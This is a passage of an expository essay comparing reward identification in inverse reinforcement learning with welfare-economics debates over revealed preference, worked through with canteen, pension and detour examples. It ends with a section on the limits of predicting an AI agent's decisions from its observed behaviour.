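| Best options are the most likely, or the reverse on both menus | D is the best of the four dishes or the worst |
| The same, but the reversal may apply to only one menu | Nothing about whether D is better than A |

The second row shows that the observer doesn't need exactly the same model on both menus if the person is more likely to choose better dishes on each. But if the person may seek out good dishes on one menu and bad ones on the other, the observer can't tell from the new choices whether D is better or worse than A.

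Different groups of people can take the place of different environments. Norets and Tang consider groups with the same rewards but different transition probabilities, such as workers with private pensions and workers with public ones. As in Cao and colleagues' result for maximum causal entropy, two groups whose transition probabilities differ enough can determine the rewards up to an added constant, if the shock distribution is known and the same for both. A change in only a few transition probabilities may not be enough. The observer also can't check from choices alone that the two groups have the same rewards. They may not if, for example, workers who value leisure more chose jobs with a particular kind of pension.

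Data can therefore reject a family or narrow its union set, but cannot show that the family contains the true model. Of the four people who choose 60, 30 and 10% on the original menu, only two have true rewards that fit the assumption that better dishes are more likely to be chosen. An observer who makes this assumption gets the same set for all four, and can't tell from the set which two people the assumption is right about. More menus might expose some of the errors. But by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, some planner outside the family would also fit any choices the person made on those menus, and could do so with any reward function.

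## The same dispute in welfare economics

Economists who advise on policy also have to judge what is good for people who sometimes choose badly, and they disagree about whether they need a model of people's mistakes to do so. For example, if employees tend to keep whatever workplace pension contribution rate is already on the form, their choices do not show which rate is best for them.

### A ranking that uses only choices

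In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to answer such questions without a model. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of available options and d is an ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that the analyst does not count as part of the options. Examples are the time of the choice, how the person sees the options, and how prominent a default is.

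An option x is unambiguously better than y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose Nora can pay 0, 6 or 20% of her salary into a pension, and the ancillary condition is the default rate. If the default is 0 or 6%, she keeps it. If it is 20%, she switches to 6%, or to 0% when that is the only alternative. She never chooses 20% when either other rate is available, so both are unambiguously better for her than 20%.

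This conclusion requires no theory of what Nora truly prefers. Bernheim and Rangel distinguish two ways to understand ordinary welfare economics. In the first, choices are a good guide because they reveal a person's real objectives. In the second, which they adopt, choices are a good guide simply because they are the person's own. The analyst then needs to know only what the person chooses in each situation, not whether the choices come from careful calculation or from habit.

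A ranking is of little use if it contains a cycle. Economists usually rule out cycles by assuming consistent preferences, but P* requires only the assumption that people always choose something. Suppose that under P* a were better than b, b better than c, and c better than a. If someone were offered all three, a would rule out choosing b, b would rule out c, and c would rule out a, leaving nothing to choose. That contradicts the assumption, so P* cannot contain a cycle.

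Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* ranks as many pairs as possible without overruling a choice. If P* does not rank x above y, the person sometimes chooses y when x is available. Any method that ranked x above y would have to treat that choice as wrong.

### When choices conflict

P* does not rank 0 against 6%, although that ranking may be exactly what the government wants to know. Nora chooses each over the other under some default, so neither is unambiguously better.

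Conflicting choices can still put useful limits on what something is worth to a person. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, describes someone who would accept anything between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on how the question is put. The analyst can conclude that the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to this person.

In the original canteen, however, P* ranks nothing. The person sometimes chooses each dish when the other two are available.

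If the person's choices under each ancillary condition follow a consistent ranking, and every set of options can occur under every condition, then x P* y holds exactly when all those rankings put x above y. Adding a condition can create new disagreements between the rankings but cannot resolve existing ones. Bernheim and Rangel accept that a theory covering every conceivable situation might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide".

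The analyst also has to decide what belongs to an option and what is ancillary. If "6% by default" and "6% against a default of 0" were different options, Nora's choices would no longer conflict. But if the analyst put every feature of a situation into the description of the options, each option would be available in only one situation, and no choice would be a guide to any other. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else chose on the person's behalf. A red car is red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. The time at which the person decides is a fact about their own act of choosing, so it is ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere.

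### Deciding which choices count

An analyst who wants a more informative ranking can discard some of the choices. If the analyst discards the forms with a default of 0, Nora's remaining choices rank 6% above 0, but keeping only those forms reverses the ranking. The result depends on which forms the analyst discards, so the analyst needs a good reason for discarding them.

Asking Nora which of her choices to trust would not settle the question, because her answer would be another choice, made in its own situation, and could conflict with the others.

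Bernheim and Rangel's main criterion is that the person misunderstood the options. People may overlook some options, forget relevant facts, or forecast the consequences wrongly. In one example, someone chooses x after hearing a description of the options, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark or the person is blind, the first choice is the better guide. We can conclude this without knowing anything about x and y or whether the person likes them.

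On this account, a mistake is a choice made in a suspect situation that contradicts the person's choices in situations that are not suspect. Bernheim illustrates this with a woman who takes a yellow box instead of a red one because she remembers seeing bananas in the yellow one. The yellow box contains pears, and the red one contains apples. If she would take the red box after looking inside both, her first choice was a mistake. The analyst can check this by asking her what she thinks is in the boxes and then letting her look. The definition avoids the circular reasoning in which analysts identify mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences, but infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes.

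Bernheim, Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi used the same approach to evaluate financial education. They asked people how much they would pay for pairs of equivalent investments, such as $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days and a plain promise of $24 in 15 days. Someone who would pay different amounts for the two may have misunderstood the first, or the two descriptions may have drawn attention to different things the person cares about. The analyst therefore discards the choices about the first investment only if the person also fails a test on compound interest. The lessons improved people's knowledge but did not, on the whole, bring the two valuations closer together.

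Bernheim describes a man who saves nothing for retirement if left alone and 10% of his income if he sees advertisements with happy retirees on cruise ships. After a session with a neutral adviser, he demonstrably understands his options and saves 8%. If he could save only 0 or 10% after the session, he would choose 10%. Bernheim relies only on the choices made after the session and concludes that the advertisements make the man better off. If Nora chose 6% over 0 after a similar session, regardless of the default, her choices would also give a clear answer.

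This is an advantage over assuming a preference for saving, because evidence can show whether someone understands compound interest. The analyst must still judge how much understanding is enough. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to call a situation "provisionally suspect" without hard evidence, provided that others can check whether the conclusions change when that situation is included again.

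The criterion also does not cover every kind of bad choice. The person who is happiest with C but gives in to A knows what is on the menu. Bernheim and Rangel mention that evidence of impairments that stop people from doing what they want may also be relevant. But to recognise such an impairment, the analyst would seem to need some idea of what the person wants.

Another possibility is to follow the person's usual choice and ignore the exceptions, which in the canteen would make A the best dish. This is close to assuming that the options chosen most often are the best. Bernheim and Rangel doubt this approach because there are many ways to count how often a situation occurs, and because the rare situation may be the one in which the person chooses well.

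### What removing an option can show

*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) argues that analysts should model the way people choose. In its model, a person has a fixed ranking of all the options but notices only some of those available, and picks the best one they notice.

Let Γ(S) be the options the person notices when the set S is available. The model's main assumption is that

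Γ(S without y) = Γ(S) whenever y is not in Γ(S).

Masatlioglu and colleagues call Γ an attention filter if removing an option the person had not noticed does not change which options they notice.

Suppose the person chooses x, but chooses something else when y is removed. If they had not noticed y, removing it would have left the same options under consideration, and they would still have chosen x. So they must have noticed y and preferred x. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that the choices establish only these preferences and those that follow from them by transitivity. For any other pair of options, either one could be ranked higher, with some attention filter that fits the same choices.

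Both papers analyse a customer who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, but chooses A when all three are available. The customer never chooses B when A is available, or C when B is available, so P* ranks A above B and B above C. Masatlioglu and colleagues conclude only that A is better than B, because removing B from the three options changes the choice from A to C. C could be the customer's favourite if the customer overlooks it whenever B is available.

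The two methods can also contradict each other. Masatlioglu and colleagues imagine a supermarket with two aisles that hold two products each. Products x and y come in boxes too big to share an aisle. The staff fill the first aisle first. They always put y and z there when they have them, and put t there only if space remains after they have placed everything else. The customer likes t best, then x, then z, then y, but visits only the first aisle.

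| Products on sale | In the first aisle | The customer buys |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | y | y |
| x, y, z, t | y, z | z |
| x, z, t | x, z | x |
| x, t | x, t | t |

The customer never buys x when y is on sale, because x is then in the second aisle. P* therefore ranks y above x, the opposite of the customer's real preference. The attention model ranks them correctly. Removing y from the full range changes the purchase from z to x, so z is better than y. Removing z as well changes the purchase from x to t, so x is better than z, and therefore better than y.

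Bernheim and Rangel could reply that the customer did not know what was on sale, so the analyst should discard every situation in which the second aisle had anything in it. This would remove the wrong conclusion, but it would also leave no situation in which to compare x and y, since they are never in the same aisle. Someone would have to put both boxes in front of the customer and see which one they took. The attention model avoids the need for a new observation by relying on the assumption about what people notice.

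That assumption may be false. On a crowded shelf, removing a product the customer hadn't noticed may make another one easier to see, and so may change what they choose. With no restriction on what people notice, any preference fits any choices, just as any reward function fits any policy if there is no restriction on the planner.

The model is also surprisingly weak when someone's choices are perfectly consistent. Removing an option they did not choose then never changes what they choose, so the analyst learns nothing about their preferences. They may have considered every option, or noticed only the one they took. Both P* and ordinary economics would rank all the options in this case.

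### The preferences that a distortion allows

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, start from a person who displays different rankings on different occasions. They assume that the person has one true ranking, ≻, and that some mental process distorts it. A distortion function D gives the set D(≻) of all rankings that a person with the true ranking ≻ might display. If O is the collection of rankings the analyst has observed, the possible true rankings are

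{ ≻ : every ranking in O belongs to D(≻) }.

This has the same form as a feasible reward set, with a ranking in place of the reward function and D in place of the behavioural model. When several distortions are plausible, Rubinstein and Salant reject those that cannot explain the data and form a union set of every ranking that fits the data under at least one of the remaining distortions.

In their first example, a person's choices follow the ranking c, a, b on Mondays and a, c, b on Fridays. P* puts both a and c above b but does not rank a against c. Rubinstein and Salant suggest that the person looks through the options in alphabetical order and takes the first one that is good enough, by a standard that varies from day to day. If nothing is good enough, the person takes the best option available.

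On Mondays the person passes over a and takes c, so a was not good enough and c must be better. When offered only a and b, the person takes a. Since a was not good enough, b cannot have been either, and a must be better than b. The true ranking must therefore be c, a, b, from best to worst.

The stated process therefore settles a question that the choices alone left open, but only if it is the right process. Rubinstein and Salant also study small errors of assessment, which can reverse two options only if they are next to each other in the true ranking. Small errors could produce the same Monday and Friday rankings from a true ranking of either c, a, b or a, c, b. If we allow for both processes, the union set again leaves a and c unranked, and we can firmly conclude only what P* gave, that both are better than b.

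In another example, the person reports the rankings c, b, a, d and d, b, a, c. Both put b above a, so P* does too. Suppose that whenever the person reverses two options that are far apart in the true ranking, they also reverse everything in between. Then the only true rankings that could lead to both reports are c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c, and both put a above b.

The first report cannot be the true ranking. If it were, the person would have moved d from below b to above it in the second report without reversing b and a, which the assumption rules out. The example shows that even when a person's answers all agree, we can infer nothing from them about a hidden preference until we assume something about how the person distorts it. It does not show that P* is often wrong, because the assumption is rather special.

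### Why one model can support opposite conclusions

Manzini and Mariotti contrast the two approaches in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality* (2014) and argue for models, though they also discuss the problems with them. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, borrows their phrase to say that an analyst of inconsistent choices needs a reliable "way to disrespect choice". Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, finds that researchers increasingly take the modeling approach, with models of both people's welfare and the forces that lead them to unwise decisions.

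In his later paper, Bernheim accepts that a model is useful when there is good evidence for it, but he thinks such evidence is rare. Different models often predict the same choices. Even a model that predicts every choice correctly may not determine what is good for the person.

He illustrates this with a model in which the person considers only the options for which some number u(x) is high enough, and among those picks the one with the highest value of another number, s(x). There are at least three ways to interpret it:

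- u measures how much the person likes an option and s how noticeable it is, so the person takes the most noticeable option that is good enough.
- u measures how noticeable an option is and s how much the person likes it, so the person takes the best of the options they notice.
- u and s are both things the person wants, and the person struggles to reconcile them.

The first interpretation resembles the process behind Rubinstein and Salant's Monday and Friday choices, and the second resembles the attention model. The choices are the same in all three cases, so we cannot determine which is right from any amount of choice data. Asking people how satisfied they are might help, but Bernheim expects the answers to be related to both numbers, because attractive options tend to be noticeable too.

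He also doubts that there is a true preference to recover. In his view, people weigh the different aspects of an experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and they may weigh them differently on different occasions. Nora may have no settled view of how much to save until she sees the form. If so, a model that treats her conflicting choices as distortions of a single preference will infer a definite preference where none exists. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* makes a related objection to methods that reconstruct the preferences people would have without their biases. These methods treat each person as having an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, which the person's psychology prevents it from acting on.

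Bernheim does not claim to avoid every assumption. The analyst must still decide which aspects of an outcome people care about, because otherwise it is unclear what the options are.

### How close the parallel with reward sets is

Bernheim and Rangel restrict which choices count, while researchers who build reward sets restrict which behavioural models count. The table compares the two.

| | Ranking by unambiguous choice | Set of compatible rewards |
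|---|---|---|
| A tighter restriction | Can rank more pairs of options | Can exclude more reward functions |
| No restriction | May rank few pairs or none | Excludes no reward function |
| More observations | Can remove rankings | Can exclude more reward functions |

More observations have opposite effects depending on whether the behavioural model is fixed. Rubinstein and Salant point out that each new situation is another chance for choices to conflict. When the model is fixed, each new observation is instead another condition that the reward function has to satisfy.

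We can also reproduce P* with a family of behavioural models, although Bernheim and Rangel do not describe it this way. Suppose again that the person's choices follow a consistent ranking under each ancillary condition, and that every set of options can occur under every condition. An observer assumes that one of these rankings is the person's true ranking but does not know which. In each model, one condition is undistorted and any behaviour is possible under the others. The union set then contains exactly the rankings that the person displays, and x P* y holds exactly when all of them put x above y.

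For anyone who believes in a hidden preference, P* is therefore reliable if the person reveals that preference undistorted under at least one condition. The person who reported c, b, a, d and d, b, a, c never revealed the true ranking, so P* put b and a in the wrong order.

The parallel is limited, because Bernheim and Rangel do not believe they are estimating a hidden preference. A reward set is wrong if it omits the demonstrator's true reward function, even if nobody could discover the error. P* cannot be wrong in this sense, because x P* y is only a statement about what the person chooses in the situations that count. Critics can still object that the analyst has counted the wrong situations, or that choice is a poor standard of welfare.

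The two approaches therefore differ in how they treat the person who gives in to A. In inverse reinforcement learning, C may have the highest reward even if the person would not choose it over A in any situation. Bernheim considers a similar case where an economist claims that a man who never orders salad really prefers it but is a slave to habit. If the man would not choose salad in any situation, Bernheim suspects that the preference is a contrivance. From this point of view, many of the reward functions in an unrestricted union set do not describe anything that matters for the person's welfare.

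Inverse reinforcement learning cannot simply adopt this definition, because its users usually want a reward function so they can predict or plan behaviour in new situations. P* does not predict behaviour. To apply P* to a pension scheme Nora has never seen, the analyst must already know or be able to predict what she would choose there.

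## Whether the remaining constraint is enough to act on

A set of compatible rewards can leave much undetermined and still be enough to act on. In the canteen, an observer who assumes only that the best dish is the most frequent choice can't tell whether B is better than C. But a cook who wants to serve this person the same dish every day only needs to know that A is the best. Similarly, Molinari points out that a range of values wider than it needs to be may still be enough to show that an economic policy does no harm on average.

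If A has sold out, the same set doesn't help to choose between B and C, because B may be as good as A and C worthless, or the reverse. How narrow a set must be depends on whether its user wants to choose an action in familiar conditions, improve on the demonstrator, or predict behaviour in a new environment.

### The worst case

Any policy π, not only the demonstrator's, has regret J*(r) − J(r, π) under a reward function r. A cautious user can compare policies by their largest regret over the set of compatible rewards.

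If the set contains every reward function, no policy is safe. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound from Tom Everitt and others (2017) for rewards between −1 and 1. Whatever policy an agent follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward function.

We can see why by comparing a reward function r with its reverse, −r. Under r, a policy's regret is the best possible return minus the policy's own return. Under −r, its regret is its return under r minus the worst possible return under r. The two regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst returns under r, so at least one is half the gap or more. Choosing the r with the largest gap gives the bound.

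In the canteen, let the best dish again be worth 1 and the worst 0, and suppose these values don't change from day to day. With no other constraint, serving one dish every day risks a regret of 1, since that dish may be the worst. Serving all three equally often risks a regret of 2/3, which happens if two of them are worth 0. No policy can guarantee a lower regret, because every policy serves some dish at most a third of the time, and that dish may be the only one worth more than 0.

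A modest constraint greatly reduces the risk. If A is known to be the best dish, serving it every day risks nothing, however uncertain the other rewards are. If the observer instead assumes that the demonstrator's loss is at most ε = 0.2, B may be the best dish, but A must then be worth at least 5/6, so serving A every day risks at most 1/6.

Both guarantees fail for the person who is happiest with C but gives in to A, because that person's true reward function is outside both sets. Serving A every day gives this person the worst possible result.

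### Copying the demonstrator

A declared limit ε on the demonstrator's loss provides a guarantee even before anyone computes the set. By definition, the demonstrator loses at most ε under every reward function in the set, so anyone who copies the demonstrator in the same environment also loses at most ε, or nothing if the demonstrator is optimal. With several demonstrators, the user can copy the one with the smallest limit.

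In the same environment, the set therefore helps someone choose a policy only if it helps them do better than copying the demonstrator. Armstrong and Mindermann give outperforming people as one reason to learn a reward function instead of imitating a policy. Another is that a reward function can describe a task much more briefly.

The canteen set for ε = 0.2 does support an improvement. C is the worst dish under every reward function in it, so the cook can stop serving C and keep the other two in their original proportions, with A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. The demonstrator's loss is 0.1 from eating C plus 0.9 times the regret of this mixture. Since the loss is at most ε, the mixture's regret is at most

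(ε − 0.1)/0.9,

or 1/9 when ε = 0.2. Copying risks 0.2.

Serving only the most frequent dish can be riskier than copying. With a limit of 0.29, A may be worth as little as 0.68 while B is worth 1. Serving A every day then risks a loss of 0.32, which is slightly more than copying risks, and the mixture risks 0.21.

Behavioural models that treat the choices of B and C as mistakes predict a larger improvement, because they imply that serving A every day loses nothing. As in the earlier comparison of slips with changes in appetite, this prediction depends on the model's explanation of why the person sometimes chooses B or C.

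The portal experiment by Kim and colleagues better supports computing a set. An agent that copied any one traveller who knew a single portal would miss most of the shortcuts, but the method found reward functions under which using every portal was nearly optimal.

### Choosing one reward from the set

A user who wants a single policy needs a rule for handling the remaining reward functions. Lazzati and Metelli divide existing rules into three groups. "Best-case" methods pick any reward function in the set and plan with it. "Worst-case" methods minimise the largest regret across the set. "On-average" methods weight the reward functions and minimise the average regret.

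The table applies these rules to the canteen set for ε = 0.2. The average gives every reward function in the set the same weight on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Rule | What the cook serves | Largest regret | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick any reward, such as (0.9, 1, 0) | B every day | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Minimise the largest regret | A two-thirds of the time, B one-third | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Minimise the average regret | A every day | 0.17 | 0.03 |
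| Copy the demonstrator | A, B and C at 60, 30 and 10% | 0.20 | 0.15 |

In the worst case, picking an arbitrary reward function can be worse than copying the demonstrator. Lazzati and Metelli think methods that do this are too optimistic, but that worst-case methods, which they recommended in their paper on robustness, may be too conservative. The worst-case calculation is generally hard in larger problems, and it requires the user to limit the size of the rewards because the largest regret can otherwise be infinite.

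The average rule is easier to use because return is linear in the reward. A policy's average regret is therefore the average of the best possible returns minus the policy's return under the average reward function. The first term does not depend on the policy, so minimising average regret means planning with the average reward function, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid of the set.

The centroid depends on how the rewards are weighted, and weights that seem neutral can favour some policies. Suppose a driver can go home or continue to a junction with two more roads, and we draw the reward for each move at random between −1 and 1. Continuing is the better choice more than half the time, because the driver can take the better of the two roads. Equal weights on rewards therefore favour policies that lead to places with more options.

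Lazzati and Metelli avoid this bias by limiting the state values and the penalties for inferior actions instead of the rewards. Under the relevant behavioural model, every policy they consider gets the same total weight. They use the resulting distribution over rewards only to define the average, and don't claim that people's rewards follow it.

The centroids turn out to be very simple. Every reward function in the set consists of penalties plus shaping, and the state values behind the shaping range evenly around zero. The shaping therefore averages out, and only the penalties remain:

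- Under exact optimality with one action per state, all the possible penalties have the same average. After a change of scale, the centroid gives 1 to each action the demonstrator takes and 0 to the others in the states the demonstrator visits.
- Under Boltzmann rationality, the centroid is ln[π(a|s)/m(s)], where m(s) is again the probability of the most frequent action.
- Under maximum causal entropy, the centroid is ln π(a|s).

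An observer can compute these from recorded behaviour, without knowing the transition probabilities. If the behavioural model is correct, planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward function. When the demonstrator is noisy, this policy can perform better than a copy of the demonstrator's behaviour.

But the formula for exact optimality is also the reward function in one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations, under which a person wants to do exactly what they do. The formula for maximum causal entropy is the log-policy reward, which fits anyone who takes each action at least sometimes. So the centroid can be a sensible compromise between the rewards in a set without being a plausible account of what the person wants.

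The difference matters in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli tested their method on a 10-by-10 grid, then reversed the controls so that the action for moving right moved the agent left. When they planned with the centroid, the resulting policy had the agent try to repeat the expert's actions in the cells where the expert had taken them. This is correct if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but if the expert moved right to reach a particular cell, repeating the action now leads away from it.

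Kim and colleagues' selection rule favours the average demonstrator as much as possible over a poor baseline policy, so it needs a baseline. If no natural one is available, they suggest a policy that chooses all actions equally often.

With that baseline and ε = 0.2, the rule picks the reward (1, 0.67, 0) in the canteen, so the cook would serve A. If the baseline always takes C, the rule picks (1, 1, 0) instead, which makes A and B equally good. The reward it picks therefore depends on the baseline as well as on the demonstrator.

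It also adds an assumption about how well the demonstrator chooses. The person with rewards (0, 0.5, 1), who gives in to A, gets 0.25 points per lunch on average, while choosing all dishes equally often would give them 0.5. The baseline that is assumed to be worse is twice as good as the demonstrator, so a rule that favours the demonstrator's choices moves further from the truth. The assumption can be more reasonable in language-model training if there is separate evidence that the demonstrators perform better than the original model.

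### When uncertain rewards give firm predictions

A wide range of possible rewards can still give a narrow range of predictions. In their bus-engine study, Norets and Tang found that a wide range of costs fitted the manager's choices when the shock distribution was unknown. They then calculated how often the manager would replace engines if the buses accumulated mileage at a different rate. For most mileages, though not all, the range of predictions was small compared with the sampling error in a realistic amount of data.

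This stability arises because all the costs in the set lead to the same behaviour under the old conditions and, if the possible costs are bounded, a small enough change in the transition probabilities can't change the behaviour under any of them by much. The predictions also assume that the manager still maximises expected reward, with a known discount factor and the same shock distribution.

Norets and Tang also identify a kind of change for which all the rewards in the set give the same prediction, provided that the shock distribution is known. In this kind of change, the transition probabilities stay the same and the rewards change only by known amounts or a common factor. The rewards in the set differ only by shaping, and adding the same amounts to each of them does not alter that.

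For instance, the cook might offer a discount that makes B half a point more attractive. Under every reward function in the Boltzmann set with β = 1, B's share will rise from 30% to 41%. Under exact optimality, the dishes were previously tied, so every reward function in that set implies that the person will now always choose B. Each set gives a definite prediction, but the predictions differ because the sets assume different behavioural models.

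An observer who knows the discount in dollars still has to convert it into reward. For the person who walks to work, how a free bus affects the reward depends on why they walk, which is what the observer is trying to infer.

### When the environment changes

Changes in the transition probabilities or the discount factor are harder to handle. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard behavioural models can guarantee the right optimal policies after an arbitrary change of this kind, even if the model is correct. Changing only the starting state is harmless, since the best action in each state does not depend on where the person began.

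In the detour example, the true rewards are 1 for going straight and −180 and 200 for the two legs of the detour. With the correct discount factor of 0.91, the person behaves just as they would if the rewards were 1, 2 and 0. An observer with the right model therefore cannot rule out either set of rewards.

Now suppose that the second leg is closed 1% of the time and the person gets nothing when it is. Under the true rewards, the detour is worth

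−180 + 0.91 × 0.99 × 200 = 0.18 points,

so the person should go straight. Under (1, 2, 0), the detour is still worth 2 points. The observer's set supports both recommendations, although it contains the true reward function and rests on the correct behavioural model.

This is consistent with the bus-engine result, because Norets and Tang require costs to rise linearly with mileage. If the observer knew that no single reward exceeded 10 points in size, a 1% chance of closure could reduce the detour's value by at most 0.09 points. The detour would remain the better route under every reward function in the set. Predictions can be reliable after a small change in the environment if there is good reason to restrict the rewards, but behaviour in the old environment may not provide one.

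Another approach is to bound the prediction itself. Scheid, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling*, study what observed choices imply about choices from a set of options people have not yet faced. They describe varied tastes by a probability distribution. Because the data may not determine a single prediction, they find the lowest and highest predictions compatible with the data.

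A simple version of the idea works in the canteen. If the cook drops C and the person otherwise chooses as before, the 10% of choices that went to C must go to A or B, so A's share will be between 60% and 70%. This range does not depend on the Boltzmann rationality formula, which predicts 67%.

This prediction can be right whether the person likes A or gives in to it, so it helps the cook decide how much of each dish to prepare, but not which dish would be best for the person.

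### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Knowing the reward function exactly would not always be enough to predict behaviour either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an AI system that maximises expected utility. The observer can see the utility of each outcome and knows that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed. The observer is uncertain only about what the system believes will happen in other environments.

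In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. A particular blood-pressure status occurs in 40% of patients, and among them treatment 1 always works while treatment 0 works half the time. Suppose a second drug now gives every patient this status. The observer cannot be sure that the AI will choose treatment 1, even though that choice seems obvious.

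The evidence covers only the 40% of patients who naturally had this status. They contribute 40 percentage points to treatment 1's success rate and 20 to treatment 0's. The other 60% may respond differently once the drug changes their blood pressure, and each treatment could work for anywhere from none to all of them. So the AI may believe that treatment 1 will work for anywhere between 40 and 100% of patients, and treatment 0 for between 20 and 80%. Treatment 1's expected advantage could therefore be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points.

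More relevant evidence can settle the question. If 90% of patients naturally had this status and the success rates within the group were the same, treatment 1 would work for at least 90% of all patients and treatment 0 for at most 55%, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues give a general condition under which an observer can exclude a decision this way. They also prove that if the system has information that something has changed, but not about how, the observer can't exclude any decision.

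If the AI's beliefs about the original environment may be slightly wrong, the lower end of the range for treatment 1's advantage falls from −40 to −55 points. If the AI does not always notice small differences in utility, the observer can exclude a decision only when another is better by more than a stated margin, and the size of that margin is again an assumption about how rational the AI is.

The AI may also have learned a goal that differs from the one the observer measures. If the AI counts an outcome as good at least 90% of the time when the measured outcome is good, its preference between the treatments is still bounded, although more loosely. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, the bounds disappear, and past behaviour rules out neither treatment.
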